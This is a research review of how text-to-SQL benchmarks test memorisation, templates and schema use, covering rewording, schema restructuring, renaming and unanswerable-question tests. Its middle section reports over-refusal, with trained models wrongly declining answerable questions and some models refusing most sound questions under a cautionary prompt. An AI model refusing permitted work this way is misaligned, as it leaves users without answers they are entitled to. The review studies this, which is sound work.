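So Gemini had been supplying the real names itself, but this doesn't show that it remembered them, because the business terms closely resemble the column names. For example, the term for an album's identifier is `Album__albumId` and the column is `AlbumId`. Even without the tool, the agent had seen the names of 80% of the columns that the reference queries use. It could therefore have achieved most of its success by copying a term and dropping its prefix, without remembering the database.

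The gap between models was larger on Google's BigQuery platform, where the agent also had to infer which project and dataset held each table. Without the tool, Gemini solved 58.2% of 197 tasks there and Qwen3.5-27B solved 9.6%. Gemini may have seen more of these public datasets in training, or it may be better at guessing how people name things.

Models guess much less successfully when they have fewer clues. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports that, without schema grounding, 97.6% of GPT-4o-mini's queries for an Oracle database failed because they used names that did not exist.

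### Deleting what the answer needs

If the schema lacks a column that the answer depends on, and nothing else can replace it, the model should refuse to answer. Refusal tests show whether a model checks that the schema contains what the question asks for.

In EvoSchema, Zhang and colleagues deleted either a table or some columns that the reference query uses. They trained Code Llama, an open model from Meta, on such examples together with ordinary ones. When a deletion made a question unanswerable, the model had to reply that the table information or the column information was insufficient. It replied correctly to 84.0% of the questions with missing columns and 83.9% of those with a missing table. It refused but gave the wrong reason for another 5.0% and 1.6% respectively, and it wrote a query for the remaining questions, about 11% and 15%.

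The training also made the model refuse questions that it could have answered. The rate depended on what the team had done to the schema:

| Schema given with an answerable question | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.8% |
| Unused columns deleted | 8.3% |
| Tables merged | 5.0% |
| Columns added | 4.7% |
| Irrelevant tables added | 0.4% |
| Tables split | 0.3% |

Wrong refusals almost disappear when the prompt contains more tables than usual. EvoSchema's original prompts list only the tables that the answer needs, and the examples with a deleted table list one fewer. The model may have learned to refuse when the schema is short, which would be another layout habit, rather than to check the schema against the question. Zhang and colleagues explain the wrong refusals only as a general shift towards caution. Testing prompts that have a needed table deleted and several irrelevant ones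 added would help decide between the two explanations.

This result comes from one small model trained to refuse. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models without such training, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,800 flawed questions paired with their sound originals. In 200 of the pairs, the schema lacks a table, column or link that the answer requires. Other pairs contain an ambiguity, a contradiction or a request that SQL can't express.

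With an ordinary instruction to write SQL, the models noticed 31.9% of the flaws on average, and the best model, Opus 5.5, noticed 49.2%. When the prompt warned that the question might contain errors, the average rose to 67.2%. With the warning, the average was 58.6% for the 200 questions with missing schema parts and 92.3% for questions that openly conflict with the schema. Conflicts are visible in the prompt, but a model can notice a missing column only by looking for it and not finding it.

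A third prompt told the models that the question was flawed. They then noticed 93.1% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 52.3% of the sound original questions. Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for 0.4% of the sound questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 94.1%. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect flaws, unless the same model also answers sound questions when given the same prompt.

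These tests are better evidence about a model's caution than about memorisation. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% of them the model had made an assumption that the prompt did not support, such as a substitute for the missing information. This category would also include column names recalled from training, so it does not separate guesses from memories. Separating them would require counting the queries that contain a deleted column name too odd to guess, such as A2 in BIRD.

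Deleting schema information does not always make a question unanswerable. If a program removes a column with the patients' ages but leaves their dates of birth, the answer is still in the database, and a model that works out the ages is right to write a query. Other benchmarks use human review to avoid such cases. For *Query Carefully*, Saxer et al. (2025) reviewed 80 unanswerable questions by hand and kept questions about a missing column apart from questions about a missing value. *ABISS* (2026) separates questions that the schema cannot answer from vague ones such as "List recent courses", where the model should ask what "recent" means.

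### Rewording the question and keeping the schema

A model can also retrieve a stored query from the wording of the question. In that case, changing the wording should make the model less accurate even if the prompt contains the full schema. SPENCE, the rewording test by Safarzadeh and colleagues, is based on this idea. They parsed each question and its ten rewordings into trees of grammatical relations, then ranked the rewordings by how many edits it took to turn the original's tree into theirs, from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (most distant).

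Besides Spider and BIRD, the tests covered SParC and CoSQL, two conversational benchmarks from 2019, where only the last question was reworded. On Spider, accuracy fell from rank 1 onwards, by ten points or more in total. On SParC, it held or rose slightly for the first three ranks and then fell, in some cases by 10 to 15 points or more. On CoSQL, the decline was smaller and began around rank 6. Accuracy on BIRD barely changed at any rank.

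To measure how steady the decline was, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of ranks, $n_c$ is the number of pairs of ranks in which the more distant rewording has the higher accuracy, and $n_d$ is the number in which it has the lower accuracy. A value of −1 means that accuracy fell at every step, and 0 means no trend. The average over the six models was −0.89 on Spider, −0.76 on SParC, −0.71 on CoSQL and −0.35 on BIRD. The measure does not depend on the size of each fall, so a loss of a tenth of a point per rank would also give −1.

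The team ruled out several other explanations for the fall in accuracy. The distant rewordings were not much longer than the close ones, and the trend held among rewordings that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not change the pattern. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the Spider rewordings instead of GPT-5, accuracy still fell, by 6 to 8 points at rank 10 for the three models tested.

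A decline with distance is therefore well supported on Spider, but whether contamination causes it is a separate question. The way GPT-5 produced the rewordings also complicates the comparison with BIRD. GPT-5 had to write questions describing what the reference query does, given that query and the schema, so details of the query could appear in the question. For example, one BIRD question asks about schools under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District, but several rewordings ask about schools "with a DOC value of 52", which names the column and gives the code to look for. Such hints could offset a loss from unfamiliar wording, and may be why most models scored slightly higher on the first few BIRD rewordings than on the originals.

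Some Spider rewordings changed the question. For example, one question asks for the distinct countries of singers over 20, but its rewording at rank 8 asks how many such countries there are. A model that answers the new question correctly gets no credit. The judges who compared Spider rewordings with the originals saw no trend by rank, so this is unlikely to cause the decline, but nobody made the same check on BIRD.

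The two benchmarks also tend to produce different mistakes. According to *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), the main difficulty in Spider is composing the SQL, while in BIRD it is the size of the databases and connecting the question to the right data. A new sentence structure in the question could easily lead a model to compose the SQL wrongly but have little effect on whether it finds the right column. Accuracy would then fall more on Spider than on BIRD, even if the models had seen neither benchmark before.

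Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the link they draw with the benchmarks' age is only a correlation. SParC and CoSQL reuse Spider's databases and come from the same research group, so they are not independent of Spider, and the comparison is in effect between one family of benchmarks and BIRD.

Spider also does not match their own description of a contaminated benchmark, in which accuracy stays stable under small rewordings and falls sharply under large ones. SParC and CoSQL behave this way, but Spider, supposedly the most contaminated, loses accuracy from the first rank.

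One failure suggests a cause other than contamination. A model answered the singer question correctly when it asked for "all distinct countries" but left out DISTINCT when a rewording asked for "the unique countries". The model may have learned a template that matches the word "distinct" in a question to DISTINCT in the query, which doesn't require remembering this particular question. Contamination and templates would produce the same decline on Spider. On Spider-style questions about databases the model has never seen, a model that relies on templates would decline just as much, while a model that recalls Spider's questions would not.

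## Predicting the form of the query from the question alone

Templates work only if the form of a query can be predicted from the wording of its question. To find out how often it can, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it with the schema hidden. Two earlier findings gave them reason to expect the classifier to succeed.

### Known queries and unfamiliar datasets

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, examined datasets that each use a single database, such as GeoQuery (US geography), ATIS (flight booking) and their own Advising (university courses). Researchers usually split these datasets by question, so a test query could be a training query with a different place or person. Advising has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, not counting differences in names and numbers. The team called this task "classification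 plus slot-filling", since a system only has to pick a known query and insert the right name.

They built a small neural network that can only select a query template from the training set, based on the question, and mark the words in the question that fill the template's slots. They compared it with five other systems on the usual question split and on a new query split. In the query split, no template occurs in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

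| Dataset | Question split, template system | Question split, best other system | Query split, template system | Query split, best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| ATIS | 46 | 51 | 0 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 57 | 71 | 0 | 40 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| Scholar | 52 | 59 | 0 | 6 |

The template system must score zero on the query split. The other systems could in principle compose new queries, but they lost most of their accuracy too. The one that scored 70% on Advising's question split got 5 of 705 questions right on Advising's query split. For 675 of the other 700 questions, it returned a different query from the dataset with the names changed.

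These systems were never given a schema, so their results don't show that models ignore one. Yu and colleagues explain that most earlier systems did not take the schema as input because they were trained and tested on the same database. Spider's split by database stops models from reusing templates with fixed names, but not general ones such as "count the rows of a table". *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) addresses this gap by masking table and column names as well as values before splitting, so that queries with the same form cannot end up on both sides.

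Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, asked whether success on Spider carries over to databases and questions created by other people. Their system, trained on Spider and WikiSQL (a large set of simple questions about single tables), reached 69.0% execution accuracy on Spider's development set. They then tested it on eight older datasets, after removing questions that require knowledge of a dataset's conventions. It scored 41.6% on GeoQuery, 24.6% on a film database, 19.8% on a database of Yelp reviews and under 10% on the other five.

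Spider's wording is part of the reason. Suhr and colleagues estimated that 72.4% of Spider's questions name every column that the query filters on, compared with 32.4% for GeoQuery and under 9% for each of the other seven datasets. One of the system's errors also seems to follow a template, since "how many" often goes with COUNT. For "how many people live in austin", the system counted rows of the table of cities, although the table has a population column.

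Other errors come from a dataset's conventions rather than from templates. In a database of academic papers, the reference query for "papers on semantic parsing" returns paper IDs, and a system that returns titles gets no credit. Conventions like this contributed to 26.9% of the errors the team analysed. The databases were also larger than Spider's (ATIS has 32 tables), and the system's simplified SQL could express only 17.3% of the ATIS reference queries. The new datasets differed from Spider in wording, size, conventions and layout at once, so the low scores can't be attributed to any one of these, whereas Li and colleagues changed only the layout.

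### A classifier without the schema

Li and colleagues described the form of a query with eleven labels. Four record whether it has a WHERE, GROUP BY, ORDER BY or LIMIT clause. Two record whether it computes an aggregate, such as a count or sum, in its output or in a condition. The last five cover ways of combining one query with another, such as UNION or a query nested inside a condition. Three of the labels apply to the query for "How many dogs have not gone through any treatment?", which needs a count in the output, a WHERE clause and a nested query in the condition.

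BERT, a language model from Google, converts the question *q* into a list of numbers *h*. The classifier then computes the probability of each label $r_i$ from *h* and a set of learned weights $v_i$:

$$\Pr(r_i \mid q) = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(v_i^{\top} h)$$

Joint accuracy is the percentage of predictions in which all eleven labels are right. For comparison, the team trained a version that also sees the schema, using the part of RAT-SQL that encodes the question and schema together. They tested both versions on eleven pairings of a training set and a test set. The table gives joint accuracy for some of these pairings.

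| Trained on | Tested on | Question only | Question and schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Spider | 86.08 | 87.34 |
| SParC | SParC | 66.92 | 66.50 |
| Spider | GeoQuery | 51.42 | 45.57 |
| Spider | Restaurants | 75.20 | 89.60 |
| Spider | Yelp | 96.40 | 93.69 |
| Average of all eleven pairings | | 79.31 | 80.13 |

Adding the schema raised the classifier's accuracy in five pairings and lowered it in six. The average was higher with the schema only because of Restaurants. Over the other ten pairings, the classifier averaged 79.7% from the question alone and 79.2% with the schema. Li and colleagues concluded that the datasets are too templated to test whether a model can adapt to a new schema.

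That conclusion holds for the eleven labels, but these leave out the parts of a query that depend most on the schema, including JOIN and DISTINCT. The query for the hospital patients with low albumin has one label, WHERE, whether the patients and the laboratory results are in two tables or one. A classifier could therefore label both versions correctly without identifying which one needs the join.

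Some of the high scores may also reflect how little the queries vary. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted the SELECT statements in each query and found exactly one in every Yelp query, so the labels for nested or combined queries never apply to that dataset. GeoQuery averages 1.77 SELECT statements per query, and the classifier's accuracy is lowest on it. Li and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always predicting the most common combination of labels, which would be a useful baseline.

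The question can also carry information about the schema, because annotators write benchmark questions with the database in front of them. Li and colleagues point out that an annotator who sees a table of people with an identity column may well ask "How many people whose identity is a singer?" That wording shows that the query needs a WHERE clause. Someone who had never seen the database would ask how many singers there are.

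A model may be able to use the schema to choose the form of a query even though the averages are similar. The version with the schema was trained on data in which the question's wording was usually enough to predict the form, so training did little to teach it anything else. The team had to change the schemas to find out what such a model does when the wording is not enough.

### Four ways to restructure a schema

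Li and colleagues first labelled each table by hand as an entity, such as singers or songs, or a relationship, such as who sang what. A program then restructured the schema, one transformation at a time, and rewrote the reference query to match. The table shows how each of the four transformations changes a database with a `singer` table and the query for "How many singers are there?"

| Transformation | Change to the schema | Correct query |
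|---|---|---|
| None | `singer` has one row per singer | `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` |
| Entity to attribute | Merges `singer` into `song`, which gains a `singer` column | `SELECT count(DISTINCT singer) FROM song` |
| Concept to attribute | Replaces `singer` with `people`, which has an `identity` column | `SELECT count(*) FROM people WHERE identity = 'singer'` |
| Named to unnamed | Replaces the table linking singers to songs with a foreign key | Same as the original |
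| Unnamed to named | Replaces a foreign key with a linking table | Same as the original |

The last two transformations matter for questions that connect singers to songs. The paper's example is "Who is the author of Harry Potter?" in a database where a `write` table links authors to novels. The original query joins four tables, but the correct query joins three after a foreign key in `novel` replaces `write`.

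Under the eleven labels, only the concept-to-attribute change alters the form of the singer query, because it adds a WHERE clause. Merging the tables changes `count(*)` to `count(DISTINCT singer)`, but both have the same label. The restructuring test is stricter than the classifier test because exact match accuracy also compares the contents of the clauses.

### Scores before and after

The team tested four systems trained on Spider's original training set. RAT-SQL and LGESQL build a query by applying grammar rules and choosing tables and columns from the schema. The other two use Google's language model T5, which writes the query piece by piece and so has to spell out each table and column name. One of them adds PICARD, a filter that rejects any continuation that would make the SQL invalid. The table gives the percentage exact match accuracy on Spider's development questions.

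| System | Original schema | SQL-preserving change | SQL-changing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL | 69.83 | 67.67 | 44.68 |
| LGESQL | 70.57 | 67.41 | 45.10 |
| T5 | 59.09 | 49.23 | 24.76 |
| T5 with PICARD | 67.60 | 56.38 | 26.98 |

The average is about 67% on the original schemas and 35% after the SQL-changing perturbations. One table in the published paper gives T5's score after these perturbations as 49.23, but that is its score after the SQL-preserving ones. The correct score appears to be 24.76, which matches both the 34.33-point fall printed beside it and the figure in another table.

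The overall falls in accuracy understate the effect of restructuring. When the program could not restructure the schema for a question, Li and colleagues put the original item in the test set instead. These duplicates make up 34.3% of the SQL-changing set and 14.7% of the SQL-preserving one. A system gives the same answer to an identical item, so the whole fall comes from the restructured items. On those in the SQL-changing set, RAT-SQL lost about 38 points, compared with 25 over the whole set. If the duplicates are about as hard as the other questions, RAT-SQL and LGESQL answered about 32% of these restructured items correctly, and the two T5 systems only 6% to 7%. With the same correction, the two parsers lost only 2.5 and 3.7 points on the SQL-preserving set.

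The team also restructured the schemas of Spider's training questions. RAT-SQL fell from 98.19% to 60.81% and LGESQL from 98.94% to 62.73%. The systems had seen these questions with their original queries in training, so recall of the old queries could explain the losses. Recall can't explain the losses on the development set, whose databases were not in the training data, so templates are the better explanation there.

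### Overfitting to pairs of roles

Li and colleagues traced the failures to a particular kind of overfitting. In their account, each important word in a question has two roles. In the question, it names either what is being asked for (the target) or a limit on it (a condition). In the schema, it matches a table, a column, a cell value or nothing. Together, these roles determine where the word belongs in the query.

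In the question "How many people whose identity is singer?", "people" is the target and "singer" is a condition. If the database has a `people` table with an identity column, the query reads from `people` and puts "singer" in the WHERE clause. If it has a `singer` table instead, the query reads from `singer` and "people" matches nothing in the schema. A model that has learned only some pairings of question role and schema role will treat a word in an unfamiliar pairing as though it belonged to a familiar one.

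The concept-to-attribute transformation produces an unfamiliar pairing, in which the target of the question is a cell value. For example, "singers" is the target of "How many singers are there?", but the restructured database stores it as a value in the identity column. Li and colleagues classified by hand the words in 100 randomly chosen training questions and found no target that was a cell value. The systems failed on almost all the questions this transformation produced, and the incorrect queries printed in the paper follow familiar forms. Adding restructured examples to the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy, which is also consistent with the systems predicting the form of the query from the question alone.

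The team's own counts suggest that the pair missing from training, a target that is a cell value, is only part of the cause. They classified the words in 100 questions produced by the concept-to-attribute transformation in the same way, and only 11.67% of the targets were cell values. If each question has one or two targets, most of these questions did not contain the missing pair, yet the systems failed on nearly all of them. The conditions changed more often. The share of them that were cell values rose from 25.68% to 58.04%, and the share that were tables fell from 42.62% to 15.18%. Both kinds of condition are common in the training questions.

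A simpler explanation also fits these counts. The systems may have learned that a noun like "singer" usually matches a table, whatever its role in the question, and may have looked for a matching table.

### Other explanations for the fall

The concept-to-attribute change may also make the question harder to answer, even for a careful reader of the schema. A system given only the table and column names can't tell that a table called `people` with a column called `identity` contains singers. Suhr and colleagues note that earlier work on unseen databases did not assume access to the rows. If Li and colleagues' systems were not given the rows either, some of their failures come from missing information.

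The program's awkward names are another possible cause, and the SQL-preserving test does not rule them out. That test restructured only parts of the schema that the query did not use, so a system could ignore the names. After a SQL-changing perturbation, the query often has to use them. A parser that looks for columns resembling words in the question could then choose the right form of query but the wrong column, and exact match would count this as an error. Scoring the form and the names separately would show how often this happened.

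The T5 results are the weakest evidence on this point because they changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), T5 lost 1.89 points after SQL-preserving perturbations and T5 with PICARD lost 2.83. In the published version, they lost 10 and 11 points respectively, which the team attributed to the names. The figures for RAT-SQL and LGESQL are the same in both versions.

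Faulty reference queries also contributed to the loss, since almost 10% of the restructured pairs gave a different result from the originals. If the same rate applies to the restructured development questions, these queries account for at most 10 of the 38 points that RAT-SQL lost on them. However, the paper does not specify whether the 10% figure includes the SQL-preserving pairs, whose queries did not need rewriting. Those pairs outnumber the SQL-changing pairs by about five to one in the development data, so if they are included, the error rate among the rewritten queries could be much higher than 10%.

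A very high rate of random errors is unlikely, because RAT-SQL and LGESQL recovered nearly all their lost accuracy after training on similar examples, and they could not have learned to match random mistakes. They could still have learned to match consistent mistakes, such as a DISTINCT that the program always leaves out. Retraining would also have taught them the program's rules for making up names, so the recovery does not show whether they lost accuracy because they lacked templates or because they had trouble with the names.

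Even with these allowances, it is hard to explain the whole gap between the two kinds of perturbation without templates. RAT-SQL lost about 2.5 points when the old query still worked and 38 when it did not. It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from templates. The systems are also small by the standards of 2026. RAT-SQL and LGESQL use the smaller version of BERT and learned SQL from Spider's 8,659 training questions, while large language models have seen far more SQL, written for far more databases.

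### Evidence from current models

No one appears to have repeated the question-only classifier with a large language model. Other tests have kept the question fixed and restructured the schema. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten kinds of change, and *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports that current models give substantially different answers under schemas that hold equivalent data. Neither test shows what form of query a model would choose from the question's wording alone.

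Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SQLStructEval*, come closer to this. They asked seven models for ten queries on each of 200 questions from Spider's development set. They converted the queries into a standard form that ignores details such as spacing and short names for tables, and recorded the form each model produced most often for each question. They then either reworded the question or kept the wording and reordered the tables and columns in the schema. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one variant changed the most frequent form.

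| Model | Question reworded | Schema reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.5% | 6.5% |

Rewording changed the form more often than reordering did for every model, as expected if the wording largely determines the form. This is weak evidence, though, because reordering doesn't change the schema's content, so a model that reads the schema well has no reason to change its query. Some of the changes are also probably random. GPT-5-mini's most frequent form made up only 65% of its attempts on average, so a different form could come out most frequent if the same prompt were run again. Zhou and colleagues ran only one batch of ten attempts per prompt, so their figures do not show how often this would happen.

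A change of form is not necessarily an error either. The comparison treats `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` as different forms, although both usually count the singers correctly. On the full development set, the models' execution accuracy ranged from 64% to 84%, but only 20% to 39% of their queries had the same form as the reference query. Exact match would therefore mark many correct queries as wrong, so repeating Li and colleagues' test on these models would require execution accuracy or a more tolerant comparison.

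Gemini 3 Pro keeps the same query form when a question is reworded, but this doesn't show whether it uses the schema to choose that form. A model that chose the usual form for the question's meaning, without using the schema, would do the same. Restructuring the schema would distinguish these two kinds of model, because only one that uses the schema would change the form to match.

A small model with narrow training can still behave much like the 2018 template system. *GLARE* (2026) describes an interface for querying explanations in ordinary language. The interface uses Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on questions and queries generated from templates. The model handled all the test questions that needed several familiar filters in a row, so it could recombine patterns from its training. It scored 0% on five kinds of query that were absent from its training, including window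 functions (which compute a figure over a group of neighbouring rows) and CASE expressions (which choose between values). For these questions it wrote the closest template from its training. The resulting query always ran, so a user would get an answer with no sign that it answered a different question.

This result comes from a 9-billion-parameter model trained for a single application, so it is weak evidence about leading models. Those models have seen nearly every SQL construct many times, and they are more likely to use a template that doesn't fit the schema than to have no template for the query.

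A model that chooses a common query template without examining the schema closely may also be right most of the time. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 questions, with matching queries, generated for 376 schemas. When the team reduced the queries to templates, a small number of simple ones, mostly with few joins, covered most of the questions. The generated questions may be more uniform than those that people ask. If real questions follow a similar pattern, the model's errors will be concentrated in the less common schemas where the usual template does not fit.

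## Renaming tables and columns

The parsers in Li and colleagues' restructuring test used the schema mainly to supply names. Renaming tests examine how a model gets from a word in the question, such as "diagnosis", to a column name. The model may choose the column whose name contains the same word, write a name it remembers or expects, or work out which column holds the data and copy its name from the prompt.

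### Three errors on one table

Suppose the hospital's `patient` table had the columns ID, Diagnosis, Status and First_seen, and the hospital renames the last three:

| ID | Illness | Patient_condition | Diagnosis_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lupus | stable | 1995-11-20 |
| 2 | Behcet | improving | 1996-03-02 |

The correct query for "What is patient 2's diagnosis?" now selects `Illness`. Each way of choosing a name can produce a different error:

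| Column in the model's query | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| `Diagnosis_date` | 1996-03-02 | The model matched the word "diagnosis" |
| `Diagnosis` | Error, no such column | The model wrote the old name, or the usual one |
| `Patient_condition` | improving | The model copied a name from the schema but misread it |

Execution accuracy counts all three queries as wrong, so someone has to read them to tell the causes apart. Even then, `Diagnosis` is weak evidence of recall because the name is so obvious. The third error is one that a model reading the schema would make, and a sample row in the prompt would usually prevent it.

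Schema linking by word overlap means choosing a column because its name shares a word with the question. Several parsers from before large language models were built to mark each question word that also appeared in a table or column name, and their accuracy fell sharply without the marks. The method suits Spider's explicit questions and spelled-out column names, but it fails when users don't know what the columns are called.

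### Synonyms in the question

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, reduced the overlap between question wording and schema names by changing the questions and leaving the schema alone. Four graduate students in computer science went through Spider's 7,000 original training questions and its 1,034 development questions. They replaced words that refer to the schema, and occasionally to cell values, with common synonyms, so "country" often became "nation". They avoided synonyms that would make a question ambiguous, and left "id", "age", "name" and "year" as they were. The resulting benchmark, Spider-Syn, changes 5,672 questions, usually by one word or phrase each.

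Spider-Syn keeps the column names the same, so a model that writes remembered names loses no accuracy on it. A drop in accuracy on Spider-Syn therefore points to reliance on the question's wording. The table gives exact match accuracy, in percent, for parsers trained on Spider's original questions.

| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 |
| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 |
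| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 |

These systems are now of historical interest, but the size of their drops shows how much they depended on word overlap. The true effect is a little larger than in the table because 161 of the development questions are unchanged. On the other 873, RAT-SQL with BERT lost about 25 points.

The errors were mostly in the schema names. Gan and colleagues scored each part of the queries from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the reference query. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the score for the columns in SELECT fell from 0.910 to 0.699 and the score for GROUP BY from 0.816 to 0.553. The score for SQL keywords fell only from 0.897 to 0.876. The parser still produced queries of roughly the right form, as expected if it takes the form from parts of the question that the synonyms did not change.

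The team then restored the overlap without retraining the parser. They gave each table and column a list of alternative names, and if one of these appeared in the question, they put it in the parser's input in place of the original name. With Spider-Syn's synonyms as the alternatives, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, which recovers two-thirds of the loss. Retraining on Spider-Syn's training questions reached only 59.9%. Using Spider-Syn's synonyms is unrealistic in practice because it requires knowing the user's synonyms in advance, and automatically chosen synonyms reached 56.0%. The test is still convincing evidence that the parser could answer many of these questions once the question and the schema used the same word.

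### Renaming columns in the schema

*MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2020), an early test that changed the schema itself, uses a method from software testing that needs no reference answer. A tester who doesn't know the sine of some number can still check that a program gives the same result for *x* and for π − *x*. Similarly, a parser should give the same query for two schemas whose differences don't affect the answer. Ma and Wang applied twelve kinds of change to the questions or schemas in Spider's development set. This produced 62,430 tests, of which 11,775 rename columns.

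Renaming columns changed the parser's query in only 1.1% of cases, averaged over five parsers. This is weak evidence about how parsers choose names, because Ma and Wang renamed only columns that the correct query does not use. Weak parsers can also score well on this measure, since a parser that gives the same wrong query twice counts as consistent. One of the five, SyntaxSQLNet, answered only 22.4% of the original questions correctly.

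ADVETA, the benchmark in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (2022), makes harder changes. One version replaces column names and the other adds columns that could distract a parser. The benchmark covers 81 tables from Spider, 327 from WTQ (a set of questions about Wikipedia tables) and 2,716 from WikiSQL. The Spider tables have an average of 5.45 columns. On average, the first version changes 2.62 of these per table and the second adds 3.64.

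Renaming a column that the answer needs is a SQL-changing perturbation and adding a column is a SQL-preserving one, and the two test different things. In the hospital example, a new `Diagnosis_date` column would mislead a parser that matches the word "diagnosis", but not one that had memorised the original query.

The team wanted changes that human experts can handle and parsers can't. That aim favours examples on which parsers fail, so the size of a performance drop on ADVETA is weaker evidence about ordinary renaming than it seems. The team also reports that training parsers on altered tables made them more robust to altered questions. Both kinds of alteration break the match between the question's words and the schema's, so this result fits the idea that reliance on word overlap was the weakness in both cases.

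*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used ADVETA's list of synonyms but renamed only a random sample of columns each time. It kept only the questions whose reference query uses a renamed column, and a program put the new name into the query. A second test replaced names with abbreviations from a public website, so `ranking-points` might become `rank-pts`.

A third test replaces a column with one or more others that hold equivalent data. For example, a name column becomes first-name and last-name columns, an age column becomes a year-of-birth column, and a pet-type column becomes yes-or-no columns such as `is_dog`. The table gives execution accuracy, in percent, on the same questions before and after each change.

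| Test | Questions | RAT-SQL | T5 with PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 2,619 | 65.7 → 45.4 | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Abbreviations | 2,853 | 67.0 → 44.2 | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Equivalent columns | 382 | 79.8 → 12.0 | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |

Codex was an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code. Unlike the two parsers, it had no special training on Spider's questions, and its performance fell much less when columns were renamed. Chang and colleagues suggest that its training data included many abbreviated schemas from GitHub, though they call this analysis subjective because OpenAI had not published the details of Codex's training.

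Another possible reason is that the prompt gave Codex three sample rows from each table, which can reveal what a renamed column contains. Whichever reason is right, these results count against the idea that Codex was mainly reproducing Spider's reference queries from memory, since those queries contain the old names.

On abbreviations, Codex lost only 1.6 points overall, but its answers changed in both directions. It lost about 5 points because 7.2% of its correct answers became wrong, and it gained 3.5 on questions it had previously got wrong. Some of these changes are probably noise rather than an effect of the abbreviations.

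The equivalent-column test is the hardest, but it measures more than naming, because the new column can require a different sort order or comparison value. When `age` becomes `birthyear`, for example, a query for the youngest singer must sort in the opposite direction. T5 with PICARD still sorted by `age`, which no longer existed. Yet when `pet_age` became `pet_birthyear` in another database, the parser used the new name and reversed the order. Neither database was in its Spider training data, so the first error looks like a habit of pairing "youngest" with `age`, not recall of a stored query. In another example, the parser found the new column `is_dog` but compared it with the letter D instead of "true".

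### Later models on the same tests

Language models from 2024 lose less accuracy on synonyms than the older parsers, but they still lose some. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared their system, *Solid-SQL*, with others on Spider-Syn and Dr.Spider. Both systems in the table send prompts to a general language model. *Solid-SQL* also uses a smaller model, trained partly on reworded questions, to pick out the relevant tables and columns. The main model still receives the whole schema and is told to focus on that selection. Scores are execution accuracy in percent, and the last three columns show results on Dr.Spider's tests after the change.

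| System and model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Synonyms | Abbreviations | Equivalent columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL, Llama 3 70B | 76.3 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| MAC-SQL, GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 | 59.9 |
| Solid-SQL, Llama 3 70B | 81.5 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 62.8 |
| Solid-SQL, GPT-4o mini | 80.4 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Subtracting a model's Dr.Spider scores from its Spider score gives a misleading measure of the effect of the schema changes, because Dr.Spider contains only some of Spider's questions. Even before any renaming, Codex and T5 with PICARD scored 4 to 6 points lower on the questions in the synonym and abbreviation tests than on the full development set, and 5 to 9 points higher on those in the equivalent-column test. If the same holds for MAC-SQL with GPT-4o mini, it lost 5 or 6 points to synonyms, nothing to abbreviations and well over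 20 points to equivalent columns. This rough estimate suggests that readable abbreviations were no longer much of an obstacle by 2024.

In the EvoSchema tests, Zhang and colleagues found that changes to columns lowered models' performance far less than changes to tables did. In Memon and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on renamed BIRD databases as on the originals, though it could also query the data.

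### Natural and cryptic names

Real databases often have worse names than Spider or BIRD. Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, collected nine real databases that earlier benchmarks had not used, wrote 503 new questions with queries, and sorted more than 17,000 table and column names into three levels of naturalness:

| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Full English words, or acronyms that everyone knows | `ModelYear`, `service_name` |
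| Low | Abbreviations that a non-expert can usually work out | `AccountChk`, `UsrQuery` |
| Least | Names that a non-expert needs documentation to understand | `COGM_Act`, `DfltSlp` |

They then produced clear, abbreviated and cryptic versions of each name, so they could ask the same question about the same database under all three. Differences in subject or table structure therefore can't explain a change in accuracy. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, mostly using a plain prompt without worked examples.

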